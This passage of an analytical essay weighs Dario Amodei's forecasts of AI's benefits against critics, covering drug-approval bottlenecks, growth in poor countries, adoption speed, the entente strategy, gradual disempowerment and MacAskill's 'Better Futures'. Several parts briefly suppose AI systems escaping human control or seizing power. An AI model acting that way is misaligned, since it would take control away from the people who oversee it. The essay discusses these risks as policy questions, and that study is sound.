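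Amodei sounded more worried in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that a drug candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the American or European regulatory system, partly because regulators assume that many candidates don't work or aren't safe. He thinks that without reform, AI will "simply jam or overload this system". He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions of a drug's toxicity, best dose and behaviour in the body, so that companies could skip some experiments. He also wants more early signs of whether a drug works, like bone density, especially for ageing and brain diseases, and more flexible routes to rapid approval.

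Amodei and Teslo agree about much of this. She would add quicker permission for small, early trials, as in Australia, where an ethics committee usually approves them and the regulator only has to be notified. She wants these trials because AI needs data from human patients to design better drugs, and results in animals often don't carry over to humans. Amodei expects some of the speed-up even without reform, since drugs with larger effects can be tested in smaller trials.

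How far this revises Amodei's 2024 view that many benefits seem inevitable depends partly on how long new drugs take to reach patients. Suppose AI designs an excellent drug three years after powerful AI arrives. If it takes about a year to reach patients, they get it in year four, and researchers have time to learn from it and try again. If it takes 7 to 8 years, patients get it in year ten or eleven, when the compressed century should already be over. The one-year figure is for an outstanding drug and the longer one is for a typical drug, but the forecast needs most important drugs to be treated as outstanding.

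A long wait for each drug is less serious than a limit on how many drugs regulators can handle. The FDA approves roughly 50 new drugs a year. If AI produced 500 good ones a year and regulators could handle them all, patients would wait eight years and then receive ten times as many new drugs as before. If regulators could still handle only 50, the other 450 would join a backlog that grew every year. Amodei now warns about this backlog, which he hardly discussed in 2024.

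Amodei has therefore changed his mind about what it takes to get the benefits on time, though he still expects them to arrive. He had already complained in 2024 that clinical trials were slow, but it is hard to call rapid medical progress inevitable while asking governments to rebuild the system that approves medicines.

### What 20% growth would do for poor countries

Amodei never claimed that the poorest countries would benefit automatically. In his "dream scenario", developing economies grow by 20% a year, with half of that growth coming from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would raise sub-Saharan Africa's GDP per head from about $2,000 to China's current level within 5 to 10 years.

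We can check this by multiplying $2,000 by 1.2 for each year of growth. In the second row of the table, we subtract population growth of about 2.5% a year, close to the region's current rate. In the third, we use 10% growth, which several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century and which Amodei takes as his precedent.

| GDP per head, starting from $2,000 | After 5 years | After 10 years |
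|---|---|---|
| 20% growth, constant population | $5,000 | $12,400 |
| 20% growth, population growing 2.5% a year | $4,400 | $9,700 |
| 10% growth, constant population | $3,200 | $5,200 |

China's GDP is about $13,000 per head. Even the dream scenario would take slightly more than ten years to reach that level if the population stayed the same, and about twelve with population growth. Amodei adds that the same growth would lift much of the rest of the developing world above the current American level of $75,000. To get there in ten years, a country would have to start from about $12,100 per head. China and Mexico are above that threshold, but India, at less than $3,000, is far below it.

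These errors don't matter much to his argument, because a fivefold rise in African incomes within a decade would be wonderful. It would also be unprecedented. Even existing medicines can spread slowly. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei gave the example of polio, which health workers are still trying to eradicate in remote places decades after a vaccine became available. He said that getting medicine to the developing world is the part "that I think won't happen on its own".

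### If people are slow to use AI

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a more general reason to expect delay. AI models may improve quickly, but people still have to build useful products on them, and companies and institutions have to change how they work. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's spread to take decades too, and to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

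Amodei answered arguments of this kind in January 2026, writing that "diffusion effects merely buy us time". But he was discussing job losses. Delay may help a worker whose job is at risk, but it would harm a cancer patient who needs a new treatment. If adoption is slow, the optimistic default might still prove true eventually, but many people would die before the benefits reached them.

Amodei's stronger reply is that adoption has been fast so far. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic's revenue grew roughly tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 to $10 billion in 2025. That is good evidence against a delay of decades in office work. It is weaker evidence about medicine, since a programmer can try a new tool the same day, while a doctor has to wait for approval. He said that large companies adopt even programming tools months later than small ones, because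 their lawyers and security staff have to agree.

Amodei argued in 2024 that medicine has an unusually good record of getting people to use drugs once they exist. Osteoporosis is a counterexample. According to the Institute for Progress, fewer than 15% of patients who have had a fracture receive any treatment for the disease, and doctors often prescribe older, weaker drugs when better ones are available.

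### What AI had achieved by late 2026

AI has advanced much faster in mathematics than in medicine. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. AI can now prove unsolved theorems, which is one of the abilities in Amodei's definition of powerful AI.

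Mathematics avoids most of Amodei's five limits because it needs no cells, patients or permission. Computers can also check proofs, and Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he was almost certain AI would master tasks whose results are easy to verify. He had a "little bit" of doubt about tasks such as "some fundamental scientific discovery like CRISPR", and his medical forecast depends on discoveries of that kind.

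Seven months later Anthropic announced a seemingly similar result, in which about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new system of enzymes resembling CRISPR. But CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but he suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says it does not train Claude on users' conversations.

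If he is right, the agents quickly found what people had already found, which is weaker evidence for a tenfold speed-up than a discovery nobody was close to would be. In early October nobody knew what the enzymes did. Biologists were in much the same position with CRISPR in the 1980s, 25 years before it became a gene editor. Powerful AI might shorten that interval dramatically, but this search didn't test that.

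Zasocitinib, a drug developed with AI, has come closer to reaching patients. It is a pill for psoriasis, an immune disease that causes scaly patches on the skin. Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* describes how its developers used AI to fit the molecule closely to TYK2, an enzyme involved in inflammation. The drug company Takeda then took it through final-stage trials. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda looks to 2026 FDA filing for its Sotyktu rival zasocitinib* reports that the drug met all 44 of its ranked secondary targets in two of these trials, with no new safety problems. Another trial compared it directly with deucravacitinib, an older pill that acts on the same enzyme. Stein Gold (2026), who led that trial, reports in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* that after 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, against 13.9%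 on the older drug.

By the formula above, about 72 patients in each group would have been enough to detect a difference this large. But Takeda's application relies on final-stage results from nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). Drugs are tested on so many people partly to check safety, since researchers have to give a drug to about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand. Better design can reduce the number of patients needed to measure whether a drug works, but it doesn't reduce the number needed to check safety unless regulators come to trust predictions of safety.

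Zasocitinib is only a modest test of Amodei's forecast, because human chemists designed it with specialised software, not with anything like a virtual biologist, and his 5-to-10-year period begins only when powerful AI arrives. The drug does fit Teslo's prediction about where the first successes would come, since psoriasis patients can see within months whether a drug has worked. The FDA has given the application priority review, and pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected decision date.

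## Is avoiding catastrophe enough for a good future?

Even if AI stays under human control and the new medicines arrive, the future could still be bad if a dictator controlled the AI or if people gradually lost their say in how the world is run. It could also be pleasant but far worse than it might have been. Since 2024, Amodei has written a good deal about power and jobs, but less about this wasted potential.

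### Who gets powerful AI first

Amodei did not expect AI to favour democracy by itself, so in 2024 he proposed an "entente strategy". The lawyer Ralph Losey quotes it at length and supports it in *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of AI chips, build more powerful systems quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. Its lead in AI would give it military superiority. The coalition would also offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining autocracies would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same deal than competing.

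Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. In a commentary on the essay, the writer Richard D North (2025) calls that programme disappointing because the nuclear stand-off outlasted it. North also doubts Amodei's hope that free information would slowly undermine authoritarian governments, since they are already good at controlling information.

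Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who works on AI safety, made a more serious objection in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argues that the entente would start a "suicide race", which, unlike an arms race, both sides lose if either one finishes. Tegmark thinks AI is like this because developers are closer to building AI that matches people at essentially all cognitive tasks than to knowing how to control it. He expects that if the United States hurries, China will too, and both will neglect safety.

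Tegmark's objection is that racing to secure good government makes catastrophe more likely, not that a world without catastrophe might be badly governed. To use invented figures, suppose that racing gives the democracies a 90% chance of finishing first, but leaves only a 50% chance that the winner can control its AI. The chance of controlled AI in democratic hands is then 45%. If going slowly lowers the first figure to 60% but raises the second to 80%, the chance is 48%, so going slowly is slightly better. But if racing left a 60% chance of control, the chance would be 54%, and racing would be better. People who agree entirely about China can therefore disagree about racing because they disagree about how hard AI is to control.

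Tegmark would rather develop "tool AI", which people can control and which helps with specific goals. Companies could sell it once it met national safety standards, as with drugs. Makers of more general systems would have to quantify the risk before selling them, as jet engine makers do when they show a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest and then press other countries to follow. He also thinks tool AI could provide almost everything people currently want from AI. That is harder to believe now that swarms of general-purpose agents have solved famous mathematical problems, though such agents would count as tools if people could reliably control them.

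Amodei made the best reply in January 2026, when he argued that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies enough of a lead to proceed cautiously. This answers part of the objection, because the 2024 strategy combined holding rivals back with scaling up quickly, and only scaling up quickly makes the race more dangerous. But the lead is useful only if companies slow down, and Amodei admitted that American policymakers had largely rejected even his modest proposals.

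In September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace and for verifiable agreements with authoritarian states, which brought him closer to Tegmark's position. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, goes further. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he proposes a verified deal between the United States and China to slow down, develop AI openly and spread it widely. He thinks the world economy might still double every year under such a deal, so he doesn't see slowing down as giving up AI's benefits.

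The entente also requires trusting democracies with the lead. Current Affairs, an American political magazine, accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while handing a terrible power to the American military. Amodei takes this danger seriously. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors who might use AI to seize power, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies. He would ban governments from using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. In June he added that coalition members would have to accept such limits, and that anyone facing legal action by the government should have access to AI as good as the government's.

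Amodei worries about democracies because even tyrants have always needed other people, and AI could change that. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an army of drones might not. Some researchers think ordinary workers, taxpayers and consumers have protected themselves in much the same way, mostly without realising it.

### When firms and states no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI system rebelling. In the paper's account, economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because nothing works without human labour. Workers have received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. A café serves coffee to someone who has money, and most people have money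 because their work is useful to somebody else.

AI could break this connection. If it does most work better and more cheaply than people, income will flow to whoever owns the AI, and businesses will cater to those owners. A state funded by taxes on AI companies will have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. People could still vote, but they could no longer back up their votes by going on strike.

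This outcome could come about without anyone wanting it. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision will lose business to one that does not. Employers and students will stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, so AI will take them over sooner. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect their own position. All of this could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems is not enough. They also conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent the process.

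They describe a milder and a more severe version. In the milder one, people live comfortably on investments or government payments while their share of economic power shrinks towards nothing. The economy seems to be thriving, but more and more of it serves purposes that have little to do with people. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford basic necessities. The milder version is the better test of Amodei's claim, because the severe one is plainly a catastrophe, while in the milder one there may never be a day when anyone could say that a disaster had happened.

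*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. This is questionable because a decline that takes decades gives voters time to object, and angry voters can interrupt technological progress. Retired people are another reason for doubt, since they do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. But pensioners depend on a much larger working population that expects to retire one day, and AI companies would have no similar reason to support people who don't work.

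Countries that depend on oil revenue are perhaps a closer comparison. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Saudi Arabia's rulers grew rich from oil without ever having to bargain with voters over taxes. This suggests that people can keep their influence if they have strong institutions before the state stops needing their labour. Norway has only partly faced that situation, though, because it still depends on its workers.

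Amodei largely accepts the argument. In his January 2026 essay he writes that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the whole population, and that its social contract may stop working if that need disappears. He worries that this is already starting to happen.

### Jobs, wealth and Amodei's remedies

In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. A common reply is that displaced workers have always found new jobs, as farm workers did when factories opened. Amodei thinks AI is different because it can do a wide range of mental work, including most of the new jobs that would replace the old ones. Economists also point to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Amodei answers that if AI were thousands of times more productive than people,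 human wages could be very low, and even the small cost of dealing with a person might outweigh the benefit of hiring one.

Amodei was forecasting job losses. In January 2026 he agreed that AI was probably not yet displacing jobs, and he expected some businesses to take years to adopt it. He also complained that governments lack detailed, up-to-date figures on how firms and industries use AI. Without those figures, the first losses would be hard to recognise.

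Amodei is also concerned about who will own the wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune peaked at about 2% of American GDP. The same share today would be around $600 billion, which Elon Musk had passed by January 2026. Amodei thinks AI could create far larger fortunes. He puts the value of all human labour at $60 trillion a year. A company that did a quarter of that work at a fifth of the price would bring in $3 trillion a year in revenue, and he imagines investors valuing it at about $30 trillion.

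By June he was warning that the economy could get stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". Governments usually worry that redistribution will slow growth, but he thinks growth may become easy and sharing it the main difficulty. He proposes several measures, which become more ambitious as job losses get worse:

- Governments would track job losses caused by AI much more closely.
- Wage insurance would pay people the difference if they had to take a job with a lower salary. Employers would get tax incentives to keep staff, and workers would get help with retraining.
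- If demand for labour fell permanently, a large part of the workforce would receive long-term income support, such as a universal basic income. Taxes on AI companies or higher taxes on capital gains could pay for it. Governments could also give everyone an investment account.

These measures are sensible responses to poverty, and Anthropic has promised substantial money to support its policy framework on job losses. But the measures do less to prevent disempowerment. Someone who lives on a basic income has nothing to withhold as leverage, and a government that no longer needs her could cut the payment. Investment accounts would be somewhat safer because they would make everyone a part-owner of the AI economy, though owners also depend on the state to enforce their rights. Amodei seems to recognise the limits of his plan. In January he called such measures "ways to buy time" and hoped that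 AI would eventually help restructure markets to work for everyone.

Money would not give people a purpose either, which Amodei considers the more important problem. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, accepted most of his 2024 optimism but objected that people might become spectators of progress made by machines. Amodei replies that people still devote their lives to chess and mountain climbing, even though machines do both better. This is a good answer for people who want to excel at something, but it is less helpful for those who want to be needed.

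### Surviving but falling far short

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, that humanity could survive, prosper and still achieve only a small part of what was possible. One reason is that a society can make terrible moral mistakes without noticing. Many people in the past saw nothing wrong with slavery, and we may be making a comparable mistake about farm animals, or may soon make one about conscious AI systems. Another reason is that a future might have to go right in several ways at once. If its value were the product of five factors and we achieved 63% of the best possible result on each, the future would be only about 10% as good as it could have been.

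In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), MacAskill uses the same kind of formula as the leverage argument. He multiplies the chance of survival, p, by the value of the future if we survive, V, measured as a fraction of the best future we could feasibly reach. He suggests 80% for p and 10% for V, which makes the expected value 0.08. Raising p to 100% would add 0.02, while raising V to 100% would add 0.72, which is 36 times as much.

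The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the two starting figures. The gain from perfect survival is V(1 − p), and the gain from perfect flourishing is p(1 − V).

| Chance of survival (p) | Value if we survive (V) | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 75% | 90% | 0.225 | 0.075 |

In the second row, which might suit someone who expects AI to kill everyone, the two gains are equal. The third row combines Amodei's 75% chance of things going really well with the assumption that a surviving civilisation would get most things right. Survival then matters three times as much as flourishing. The case for putting catastrophe prevention first therefore depends on expecting V to be high, which Amodei does because of his view of moral progress.

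Amodei thinks basic intuitions about fairness and freedom were already leading humanity towards democracy. The last few centuries partly support this, since most countries have abolished slavery and given women the vote. But people had much the same intuitions for the thousands of years when slavery was normal. North says he loves this account of history but thinks progress may now have stalled.

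Gradual disempowerment is another problem for Amodei. Democracy may have spread partly because industrial states needed educated workers and willing soldiers. If so, we can learn little from that trend about a world in which states need neither. Basic intuitions that nearly everyone shares, such as valuing fairness, also leave some questions open, such as whether a million copies of an AI system should have a million votes.

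Even if V is low, people may not be able to do much about it now. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, says that flourishing is probably harder to influence than survival, and claims only that the two deserve roughly similar priority. *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* reports that he considers this difficulty the strongest argument against his view. The figure of 36 compares two kinds of perfect success, neither of which anyone can achieve, so it is fairer to compare small improvements. On his figures, one extra percentage point of survival is worth as much as raising V from 10% to 10.125%. Even this small increase means making the whole future 1.25% better, and nobody knows how to tell whether they have done so.

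Some opportunities do exist, because AI companies are already deciding what values to give systems that may one day advise billions of people. Amodei wants these systems to care about their users' long-term interests in a way that thoughtful people would endorse, and says this requires more than stopping the systems from seizing power. MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia", his term for a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a nearly perfect future. He does not want anyone to impose a particular ideal either. Preventing a permanent dictatorship would help with both survival and flourishing, because a dictatorship would remove the chance to correct mistakes.

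MacAskill and Moorhouse could be right and Amodei's claim could still be true. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a contributor warns against assuming that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one must be bleak. Our own world with all its suffering removed might be such a future. Most people would call it "fundamentally positive", which is all that Amodei promised. But if it were only a tenth as good as it could have been, Amodei's claim would no longer show that catastrophe deserves most of our attention.

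### Should all of these count as risks?

Amodei could answer many of these objections by saying that his "risks" already include the problems they raise. His January 2026 essay describes five kinds of risk. Seizure of power includes an AI-backed dictatorship, economic disruption includes ordinary people losing political influence as well as jobs, and indirect effects include the loss of human purpose. If "risks" is read this broadly, someone who says that gradual disempowerment could spoil the future is agreeing with him.

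The wide meaning makes the claim nearly true by definition, but only because it includes indirect effects. Amodei calls these a "catchall for unknown unknowns", and almost anything that went wrong would fit there. North makes a similar complaint about the 2024 essay, finding it tautologous to say that the world will be better if everything goes right. Without indirect effects, the claim would be that only four specific dangers could prevent a good future: AI autonomy, destructive misuse, seizure of power and economic disruption. That would be informative but probably false, since a complacent civilisation could waste its potential without suffering from any of them.

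Widening the meaning of "risks" also changes what follows from the claim. Mass unemployment and extreme wealth could result from markets delivering AI's benefits very efficiently, whereas the leverage argument treats those benefits and the risks as separate. Someone who wants to reduce the risks might then do as much good by working on tax law or limits to surveillance as by studying misalignment. Amodei's own proposals reflect this, since only one of the five policy areas in his June essay is mainly about making AI models safe.

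Amodei has a better defence that keeps the narrow meaning. Avoiding catastrophe may be enough because a civilisation with safe, powerful AI could use it to solve its remaining problems. He expressed this hope in January, though he said it was not guaranteed. It makes sense to deal with irreversible disasters first. A country of geniuses might well design a better tax system than any we have now, but the people who owned the wealth would still have to agree to share it. Amodei's hope also depends on the AI "genuinely working on our behalf", which gradual disempowerment puts in doubt.
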